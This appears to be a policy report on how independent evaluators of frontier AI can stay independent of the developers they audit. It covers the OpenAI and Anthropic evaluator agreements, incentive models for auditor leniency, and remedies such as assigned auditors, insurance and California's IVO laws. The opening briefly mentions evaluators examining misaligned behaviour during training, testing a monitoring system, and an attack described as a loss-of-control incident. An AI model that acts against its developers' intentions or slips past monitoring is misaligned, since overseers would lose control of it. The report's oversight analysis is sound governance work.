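OpenAI's other three agreements differ in purpose and access. METR will examine misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with what people intended) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results the developer wants. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits, and its access includes copies of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a further test of the monitoring system.

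Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after the later stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of them.

OpenAI also has a legal reason to be careful about what evaluators publish. California sued the company the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A critical evaluation could help the state's case, so OpenAI may be more inclined to treat evidence as confidential, though there is no sign yet that it has done so.

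### How the agreements compare with evaluators' principles

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

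Anthropic's agreement with METR meets much of this on paper. METR can discuss redactions, and its team has access close to an employee's. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). The clearest departure is the exclusion of architecture. Employees' freedom to share information is also not quite the same as a right to private interviews, which would protect people who do not want their managers to know what they said.

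OpenAI's agreements fall further short. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. It also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and it can withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI could cite intellectual property to withhold the training details that Apollo needs to test its first claim.

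Apollo Research's general rules on conflicts of interest and communication contain fewer formal requirements. It excludes staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results. Its right to explain redactions helps it follow the second rule. But Apollo would have to decide for itself when a report had lost so much evidence that it misled readers, and it may hope to carry out some of the further embedded evaluations that OpenAI has said it plans.

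Critics focused on the gap between OpenAI's agreements and what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued they did not have the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He hoped the first phase would lead to wider access.

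Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams, and that it set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. That is a reason to read the magazine's judgements with some caution, but many of its facts came from the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

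The more serious of these objections is to OpenAI's power to approve team members. OpenAI has a good reason to check whether a visitor could leak its secrets, but it could use the same power to exclude someone who had criticised it. Giving evaluators different terms is easier to defend, because an evaluator who studies a model's internals needs different access from one who reviews test methods. OpenAI says it bases access on what each evaluation needs. It also described the agreements as a first phase and said that longer embedded work would follow.

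### What evaluators have published so far

METR's list of publications, as of 23 November, doesn't show whether its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report drew on the six researchers' new access. METR published the earlier review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that access, so it had probably done much of the work under its previous arrangements. The list includes no report on OpenAI's reinforcement learning run.

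If Apollo's four months at OpenAI began when OpenAI announced the agreement, they will end around mid-March 2027. Apollo's reports will probably be the first test of whether OpenAI confirms unflattering statements from its staff.

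## Which safeguards weaken the dependence, and what is the evidence for each?

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 give evaluators some protection over what they publish. But the developers still chose the evaluators and will decide whether to invite them back. Other safeguards would change who makes those decisions, or what an auditor gains or loses by being lenient.

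An auditor profits from softening a report when qV exceeds pL, where q is the added chance that an adverse report loses the client, V is the client's value to the auditor, p is the chance that the softening is discovered, and L is the loss discovery would bring. A safeguard helps if it lowers q or V, or raises p or L. In the earlier example, the expected cost of honesty was 0.5 × $5 million, or $2.5 million, and the expected cost of softening was 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million.

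Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit schemes, including those for nursing homes and organic food, and reviewed research on what keeps auditors independent. Brundage and colleagues used similar lessons to propose rules for frontier AI.

### Assignment by a third party

If a regulator or an independent fund chose the auditor, the developer could no longer replace one that reported a problem, so q would fall. In the example, honesty becomes cheaper for the auditor once q drops below 20%, because 0.2 × $5 million is $1 million.

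The Gujarat pollution experiment is the best evidence for assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them, although the researchers also changed how auditors were paid and had the auditors' work rechecked. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections, credit ratings, supply chains and accounting that also supports assignment. They conclude that audited companies should ideally not select their auditors or pay them directly.

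The comparison includes no American scheme in which a public body assigns private auditors. Ten of the 13 schemes use third-party auditors. In six of those, the auditors are private, and in all six the audited company selects and pays them. In the other four, a regulator chooses the auditors, which are public bodies.

A developer could get around assignment if it had the right to reject candidates. Suppose five auditors are qualified and one is lenient. A random draw gives the developer the lenient one 20% of the time, but if it can reject up to two candidates, the chance rises to 60%. Developers have good reasons to want some veto, since an auditor might leak secrets or work for a rival. An independent body would therefore have to judge their objections.

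Assignment also does little for an auditor that still needs the developer's cooperation to get useful information. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Raji's proposed solution, in which an oversight board would certify auditors and a regulator would arrange their access to company data. Raji suggested the US Federal Trade Commission as the regulator, which already has legal powers to obtain information from companies. Guaranteed access would help a non-profit such as METR more than any rule about fees.

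The main drawback is a poorer match between auditor and job. A random draw could send a specialist in deception to test for biological risks. Drawing only from specialists avoids this, but some fields may have just one or two qualified groups. The assigning body could instead choose on merit, but that takes longer and may favour established methods, whereas a newcomer with an unusual idea can currently win work by persuading a single developer to try it.

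### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company, about what a large US company pays for its financial audit. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit lasting several months at $1 million or more, so $10 million could pay for up to ten such audits.

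The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it. That separation is essential because if developers controlled the fund, auditors would still have to please them as a group.

A fund that relies on voluntary contributions has another weakness, because a developer can leave if it dislikes a report. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year, and the fund divides the money equally among ten auditors. If one auditor writes a harsh report and the developer it examined leaves, each auditor loses $1 million a year. The auditor that wrote the report bears only a tenth of the loss, but the other nine and the fund's managers now have a reason to wish it had written a milder one. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave.

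Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They call for urgent research, with progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. The main evidence for a fund is again the Gujarat reform, which combined a fund with random assignment.

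Several evaluators already rely on philanthropic funding instead of fees from developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that this makes them independent. He mapped the links around the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation and research organisations. He found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would trust an evaluator of oil companies that had similar links to BP and Shell.

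His map shows ties rather than influence, and he says it is not exhaustive. The direction of any influence is also unclear. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a mild report, but many of these donors give because they fear AI and might reward an alarming one. Either preference is a reason for evaluators to seek funding from several kinds of donor.

Common funding could slow invention if one committee decides which methods to fund. The fund could reduce this risk by reserving part of its budget for untested methods.

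### Back-checks

Auditors who know that their work may be back-checked face a higher chance, p, of being caught softening a report. In the example, softening stops being profitable once p exceeds 12.5%. Suppose a second auditor rechecks a random 20% of audits and detects a softened report half the time. This adds a separate 10% chance of discovery to the original 5%, so p rises to 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), which is high enough to make softening unprofitable.

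If the second auditor detects only one softened report in four, p reaches just 9.75%, and nearly a third of all audits would need rechecking to make honesty profitable. Detection rates this low are more likely for judgements, such as whether a model is deceptive, than for measurements like those in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. They also suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria before seeing any results, so that they cannot later switch to a more flattering test. An oversight body could then measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

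Surprise inspections matter when the subject can change its behaviour for an inspection. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England, where patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. A developer can save a copy of a model for a later check, but it cannot preserve how its staff respond to safety warnings, so auditors need access at short notice to check the company's practices.

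A back-check can take place after release, so it need not delay a launch. But it doubles the number of outsiders who see the developer's secrets. It may also reveal one auditor's private methods to a competitor, which would weaken the incentive to develop new ones. And if the second auditor depends on the same developer, it may be just as reluctant to find a problem.

### Mandatory rotation

Rotation lowers V by limiting how long the relationship can last. In the example, softening is profitable only when at least three audits remain after the current one, so a three-year limit would remove the incentive, while a four-year limit would leave it in place in the first year. Rotation may also raise p, since the next auditor might discover what the last one left out.

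Auditor rotation can fail to prevent false reports, which were common in Gujarat despite a three-year limit on auditing the same plant. An auditor known to be lenient could replace each client it lost with another plant that wanted a lenient audit, and it faced little risk of being caught.

Raji and colleagues report strong evidence that familiarity makes auditors more lenient. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Another study found that credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

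The evidence on compulsory rotation is more mixed. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads each audit. One study found few benefits, although companies issued more restatements (corrections to accounts they had already published) in the first two years after a change of partner. This is probably because a new partner takes a fresh look and finds old mistakes. That is a real gain, but it came from changing the partner. The accounting firm kept the client, so its V stayed the same.

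Other studies that Raji and colleagues cite describe a trade-off between bias and expertise. An auditor that stays with a company learns where it keeps its records, which systems matter and which explanations to doubt. Research on food safety inspections similarly found that frequent contact may make inspectors more expert but can also expose them to social pressure and even bribery.

The loss of knowledge could be large in AI. Suppose evaluators work inside a developer in four-month placements, and a new evaluator needs the first month to learn the developer's systems. If every placement goes to a new evaluator, a quarter of the work is spent learning. If each evaluator stays for six placements, the share is about 4%. A new evaluator may also miss a change in a model's behaviour because it never studied the previous version.

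Koivula and Tlaie favour rotating auditors after a set period, as UK rules require for listed companies. A milder version would regularly change the lead evaluator but keep some of the team. This would preserve knowledge and weaken personal ties, but the auditing organisation would remain as dependent on the developer as before.

### Bans on other services and limits on reliance

Consulting, software sales and joint ventures all add to V. If the auditor in the example also earned a margin of $1 million a year from consulting for the developer, V would double to $10 million and honesty would cost the auditor $5 million. A ban on consulting would halve that cost to $2.5 million, but the auditor would still make more money by softening its findings.

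Several studies support a ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Causholli and others, which found that financial auditors did worse audits for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. Murphy and Sandino found in 2009 that pay consultants who also sold a company other services recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. Another study found no such effect on independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover, even though cross-selling could lower the quality of ordinary audits.

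The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out only "significant" other business with developers, which leaves room for argument about what counts as significant. A firm could also get around the condition by postponing a sale until the evaluation ended or by selling through an affiliate. Applied strictly, the condition would exclude Accenture from its current role at Anthropic.

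An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client's audit fees. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such a limit gives the auditor more to lose elsewhere. With ten equal clients, an auditor caught softening one report could lose the other nine, each worth $5 million. At a 5% chance of being caught, the expected loss is 0.05 × $45 million, or $2.25 million, which is still slightly less than the $2.5 million cost of honesty.

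There may not be enough frontier developers for auditors to meet even that limit. An evaluator that served five of them equally and had no other clients would earn 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need clients outside frontier AI. The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once, described in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, would make the problem worse.

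A broad ban on other services could also cut off money for research. Evaluators who examine developers' systems learn what monitoring tools the developers need, and selling those tools can pay for better tests. Letting evaluators sell to companies they do not evaluate would preserve some of that income.

### Limits on shares and job moves

An auditing firm may follow every rule about fees even though its staff hold shares in the developer or hope to work there. An evaluator with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if an adverse finding lowers the share price by 5%, regardless of how the finding affects the evaluator's employer.

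Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they examine, but would only require other team members to disclose theirs. This is a compromise, because many experts hold shares in private AI companies and cannot sell them quickly. Indirect holdings are even harder to rule out, since an index fund may own part of a developer.

They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. If a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's lead. A firm could abuse this exception by appointing a lead auditor in name only while the conflicted expert did the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial auditing has linked to better results.

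Evaluators have written some rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator, payment must not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted it early.

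Evaluators must state whether any of their staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that this does not cover someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating for a job there. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

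The checklist can miss conflicts of interest. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of the company in November 2026, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Someone who had recently worked at OpenAI also contributed to METR's study of four developers, including OpenAI, but the checklist had no entry for that job. Neither example is evidence that METR softened its findings, and METR disclosed the job talks itself even though the checklist did not require it.

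Another gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid Anthropic, for example, from controlling an evaluator of OpenAI, though it would require the evaluator to disclose Anthropic's stake. Such a conflict could make a report too harsh. Bak-Coleman cites a more flexible rule from two American heart associations, under which experts with ties to a competing company can join a discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI auditor could similarly use a conflicted specialist's knowledge without letting that person decide the conclusion.

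Strict limits on hiring from developers would leave auditors with less expertise. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. After a four-year cooling-off period, anyone who came from a developer would know mainly about systems the developer had long since replaced.

### Disclosure of fees and terms

Disclosure doesn't change q or V, but it lets readers discount the report, look for signs of leniency or refuse to rely on the auditor. This may raise p and L if someone reads the disclosure and is free to act on it.

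Brundage and colleagues say that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it, and they want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests. They also suggest a public tracker showing each developer's lead auditor and recent conclusions. If the tracker included unfinished and unpublished audits, readers could more easily spot opinion shopping, such as when a favourable report was a developer's third attempt.

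Credit ratings are a warning against relying on disclosure alone. Investors knew that bond issuers paid for ratings, but the agencies still gave more generous ratings when competition increased. Readers who learn that a developer provided 40% of an evaluator's income know to be cautious, but they cannot tell how much the money affected the conclusions.

Still, disclosure takes little effort and barely slows the work. Standard contract terms could reduce that effort further, because evaluators would not have to negotiate with each client for the right to name it.

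### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Accreditation raises L by giving the auditor a licence that it can lose. In Raji and colleagues' comparison of audit schemes, all six that use private third-party auditors have some form of accreditation. The ordinary audit system in Gujarat also had it, but auditors still filed false reports.

A licence deters leniency when somebody also inspects the work. Suppose the auditor in the example has five clients worth $5 million each, and discovery would end its business. L, the loss from discovery, is then $25 million. At a 5% chance of discovery, softening its findings costs the auditor only $1.25 million on average, half the $2.5 million cost of honesty.

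US accounting has had such an inspector since the Enron scandal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found that firms the PCAOB could inspect produced better audits than firms it could not, which were typically foreign. The two groups work in different countries and may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with inspections improving audits.

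Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI. It would accredit auditors and repeat some of their audits, and it could fine them for serious violations or revoke their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, and private-sector salaries would help it recruit. To make it harder to capture, it would have several sources of funding, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. More than one government could appoint and remove board members.

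Much of this depends on knowing what a good audit looks like. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need, so officials are still working out the entry requirements. If a board sets detailed methods too early, auditors may follow outdated steps to keep their accreditation, but if it sets only vague principles, developers can choose the auditor whose interpretation suits them best.

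Accreditation also favours firms that can afford the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do limited technical work on an audit and would offer academics extra training. This would allow people with new methods to take part in audits.

### Liability for auditors

The law could let people harmed by a model sue an auditor that negligently or dishonestly approved it. That raises L, but only up to what the auditor can pay. An auditor with $10 million in assets loses about the same amount whether a court awards $10 million or $1 billion against it.

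Reynolds and Francis found that accounting offices were stricter with larger clients, which is consistent with the idea that the risk of large legal claims makes auditors more cautious. But AI evaluators are much smaller than those firms, and the harm from a frontier model could far exceed their fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might reasonably refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful.

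A developer might also sue an auditor over an honest but critical report that caused the developer's share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. The protection must be narrow, or victims might have neither the developer nor the auditor to hold responsible. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

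### Could insurers replace hired auditors?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and hosted by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), proposes replacing auditors hired by developers with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk with its own capital at stake.

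This raises p in the inequality. An auditor suffers only if a problem emerges and outsiders blame the auditor for it, so in the earlier illustration a 30% chance of a problem emerging meant a p of about 5%. An insurer has to pay when covered harm occurs, even if nobody thinks its assessment was dishonest, so its p would be closer to 30%. If the other numbers stayed the same, leniency would cost the insurer $6 million on average, compared with $2.5 million for strictness.

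Insurers also have reasons to reduce risk after they sell a policy. LawAI gives the example of car insurers, which have offered safety training, monitored drivers and invested in research on headlight design. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick.

Fires were common, visible and limited in cost, so an insurer could learn which houses burned. Some harms from AI are similar. Tech Policy Press reports that the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for $110 million over false search results. The case has an identifiable victim, a claimed loss and a court to assess it. An insurer with enough cases like this could estimate a premium.

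Pricing rarer risks requires data that insurers do not have. LawAI explains that early cyber insurance mostly covered data breaches, because state laws required companies to report those. Companies did not have to report ransomware and many other attacks, and they often kept quiet to protect their reputation. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so even good records of past losses were of limited use for predicting future ones. Both problems apply to AI, where a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

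CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. AI insurers have the same difficulty because they cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Tech Policy Press, citing the Financial Times, reports that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

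Catastrophes are a further problem because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. An insurer with $1 billion in capital would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the claims, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. It could charge a premium far below the expected harm and still profit in most years.

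Some proposals would bring in more capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high returns but lose money if a defined disaster occurs. Trout (2024) proposes that a government agency insure developers and charge a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size. Compulsory fees would make developers pay something toward extreme risks, but a public insurer could set the fees too low for political reasons. Both the investors and the agency would need someone to estimate the risk.

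Insurance could weaken auditors' dependence on developers if insurers hired them instead. Fortune (2026) published the argument that insurers cannot cover catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment to rely on. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural employers of auditors because an insurer wants an accurate assessment, but they think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Audits of the most dangerous capabilities may therefore need some other arrangement.

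Some supporters of insurance would profit from it. According to Fortune (2026), the AI Underwriting Company helped fund AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage leads. Two co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, including Trout, work for the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which models how insurers influence safety, also lists an address at the company for its author, but states that the company did not fund the research.

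Insurance also works as a safeguard only if liability law makes developers compensate victims. Otherwise, a developer's liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to be strict. If insurance is compulsory, a cautious insurer might keep an unfamiliar design off the market by refusing to cover it, and small developers would find it harder than large ones to pay the premium or cope with the delay.

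The table rates the evidence that each remedy makes audits more honest, mostly from other industries.

| Remedy | Mechanism | Strength of evidence | Cost to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Lowers q | Moderate: a strong experiment, but with other changes | Medium: poorer matches and slower selection |
| Common fund or levy | Lowers q if the developer cannot choose the auditor | Limited: tested only alongside assignment | Low to medium: one funder may favour familiar methods |
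| Back-checks | Raise p | Moderate for measurements, weak for judgements | Low to medium: rivals may see private methods |
| Mandatory rotation | Lowers V and may raise p | Mixed | High: auditors lose knowledge of the developer |
| Ban on other services | Lowers V | Moderate: several studies agree, one partly differs | Medium: less income for research and tools |
| Limit on income from one client | Raises L relative to V | Weak: common elsewhere, untested in frontier AI | Medium: too few frontier clients |
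| Limits on shares and job moves | Lower the individual's stake in a mild report | Weak: common elsewhere, untested in frontier AI | High if strict: few experts qualify |
| Disclosure | May raise p and L | Weak on its own | Low |
| Accreditation and an oversight board | Raise L and, with inspections, p | Moderate for inspections, weak for licences alone | Medium: paperwork and outdated standards |
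| Auditor liability | Raises L up to the auditor's assets | Weak | High: auditors may refuse risky work |
| Compulsory insurance | Makes the assessor pay for harm, whoever is to blame | Plausible for common harms, weak for catastrophes | Medium to high: insurers may refuse new designs |

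## Do licensing and audit laws solve the problem?

Developers have little reason to give up control over their auditors, so the strongest safeguards would probably need a law. In 2026, California created an official status for AI auditors, and Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Both states still let developers choose and pay their auditors.

California's approach resembles a more ambitious idea, in which a private auditor would depend more on the government's approval than on any one client's.

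### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Jack Clark, who now works at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, but could choose which one.

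Suppose a city wants delivery robots to injure no more than one pedestrian per million miles. One licensed regulator might fit each robot with recording hardware, while another might test the software in simulation. Each robot company picks the regulator whose methods suit it best. The city checks the injury rate among each regulator's clients, without having to judge the methods, and withdraws the regulator's licence if the rate is too high.

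Licensed regulators could be for-profit or non-profit. Clark and Hadfield intended them to compete for companies' business, but not on how well they achieved the public goals, because the government would hold all of them to the same outcomes. A regulator could win clients by being cheaper or less disruptive, as long as its clients' robots were safe enough.

Requiring audits by licensed auditors would change an auditor's incentives in two ways. First, a developer could no longer respond to a blunt auditor by dropping outside audits altogether, although it could still move to another licensee. Requiring audits may therefore lower q, the added chance that an adverse report loses the client. Second, an auditor that softened a report would risk its licence, and with it the income from every client. Licensing therefore raises L, the auditor's loss if someone discovers that it softened the report.

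In an updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark add that private regulators could tailor their services to the outcomes that different governments require. They also cite support from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had long preferred to leave AI regulation to industry but called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

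Frontier AI may be one of the harder cases, because the government has to observe outcomes and catastrophes are rare. A city with thousands of delivery robots would soon learn which regulator's clients hurt people. But suppose a frontier developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a lenient regulator doubles it to 2%. The government would wait 50 years on average for the catastrophe, and even then it couldn't tell whether the regulator had been lenient or unlucky. It would have to judge regulators by their tests and reasoning, which the system is meant to make unnecessary.

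### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

A licensed regulator may still save money by checking its clients carelessly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government could prevent this. Their model includes AI companies, which may neglect safety, and private regulators, which may or may not notice. The government can reward the regulators in one of two ways:

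- A bounty incentive pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour.
- A vigilant incentive always pays a regulator unless it fails to detect unsafe behaviour.

Bova and colleagues found that bounties destabilise the market, while vigilant incentives can keep it healthy.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows part of the reason. Suppose the reward is $1 million per company inspected. A thorough inspection costs $100,000 more than a cursory one and catches 80% of unsafe companies instead of 20%. The table gives the regulator's average income per inspection, after subtracting the extra cost of thorough inspections.

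| Share of companies that are unsafe | Incentive | Thorough regulator | Cursory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bounty | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | Vigilant | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | Bounty | −$20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | Vigilant | $880,000 | $920,000 |

Under either incentive, thorough inspections earn $200,000 more than cursory ones when half the companies are unsafe, and $40,000 less when only 10% are. At 10%, a thorough regulator still earns enough to stay open under the vigilant incentive, but one paid by bounty loses money on every inspection and may have to close, even though its own good work may be why so few companies are unsafe.

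In general, being thorough pays when

g × u × d > c

where g is the reward, u is the share of companies that are unsafe, d is the added chance that a thorough inspection catches an unsafe company, and c is its extra cost. With these numbers, u has to exceed about 17%. Doubling the reward would halve that threshold. But Bova and colleagues warn against rewards that are too generous, because they can lead to overregulation. They make an exception for cases where the harm to outsiders is large enough to make reducing risk the priority.

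In the game, detection matters because it determines whether companies profit from neglecting safety. Suppose a company saves $10 million by neglecting safety and loses $20 million if a regulator catches it. The regulator deters the company only if its checks are thorough enough to catch neglect more than 50% of the time. Bova and colleagues call the level of detection needed for deterrence a crucial measure of the market's health.

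In their model, regulatory markets handle these trade-offs much better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. That result depends on the model's assumptions and isn't evidence about how real regulators behave. Regulatory markets also require a vigilant government, because officials can withhold payment for a missed danger only if they learn that the regulator missed it, perhaps through back-checks like those in Gujarat.

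### Would developers choose the most lenient licensee?

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the non-profit Fathom, has promoted a milder version of the idea. The government would set safety standards and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose to take part in exchange for some protection from legal liability. Freedman argued that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

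Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replied that developers would choose the quickest and cheapest IVO, so IVOs would apply the minimum rules the government allowed. Scholl, who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate at the research organisation RAND, takes his main evidence from credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. By his account, a bank that couldn't get an AAA rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one. An honest agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for inflated ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

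Scholl makes three further objections to the proposal:

- Clark and Hadfield would let a private regulator impose penalties on its clients. An IVO's only real sanction is to refuse certification, which would cut off its own income.
- Governments hesitate to punish big auditors. Scholl argues that they deliberately avoid killing off large accounting firms because so few are left, and that fines can be trivial. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.
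- Governments could assign IVOs to developers at random, but this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

The second objection is the most serious for frontier AI. The auditor in the earlier example saved $2.5 million on average by softening a report, so a fine of $745,000 would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Suppose instead that it could lose its licence, and with it five clients worth $5 million each, for a total loss of $25 million. If 20% of softened reports are discovered, this threat deters the auditor only if the government revokes the licence in more than half of those cases (0.2 × 0.5 × $25 million = $2.5 million). A government with only three or four qualified IVOs might be reluctant to revoke even one licence.

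Scholl's prediction that lenient IVOs would always win goes beyond the evidence. Competition did make credit ratings more generous, but an IVO would be in a different position if the government measured the accuracy of its work before any disaster. Random assignment also doesn't have to end all competition. The government could send more work to the IVOs with the best records, though someone would still have to judge those records.

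Fathom puts more faith in licensing. In a statement, it praises the federal FRONTIER Act for holding both AI companies and their verifiers to a public standard, that of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete by improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". This answers Scholl only if officials notice bad work in time and are willing to act. Fathom sponsored California's bill on IVOs, so it has a stake in the idea's success.

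### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the official status of IVO, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

The final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include misrepresentations in audit reports and conflicts of interest that impair independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee must not depend on the result.

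Developers don't have to hire an IVO; Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer that wants an official assessment chooses and pays the IVO, and a developer that expects a bad result can skip the assessment. This arrangement differs greatly from the market that Clark and Hadfield proposed.

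According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have protected developers whose models had been certified by a designated organisation. In a claim for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, evidence that an auditor followed an approved standard is relevant to such a case but doesn't decide it.

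Dropping the presumption gave developers less incentive to hire an IVO. But it also reduced the danger of collusion, because a developer could justify offering an IVO more for leniency if the certificate could defeat a lawsuit.

Legislators also removed a planned state commission that would have set safety standards. The Government Operations Agency must instead consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their involvement will give AI companies a say in the rules for the organisations that assess those companies.

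AB 1405 is stricter about conflicts of interest. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer "covered AI audits", which check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow several rules:

- They may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count.
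- They may not audit systems or controls that they designed or operated for the company.
- People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit.
- People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as employees of the company in the past 12 months may not work on it.

AB 1405's ban on job talks fills a gap in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. The AEF-1 checklist did not require METR to disclose one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. In an audit covered by AB 1405, the evaluator would have had to stop the talks or leave the project.

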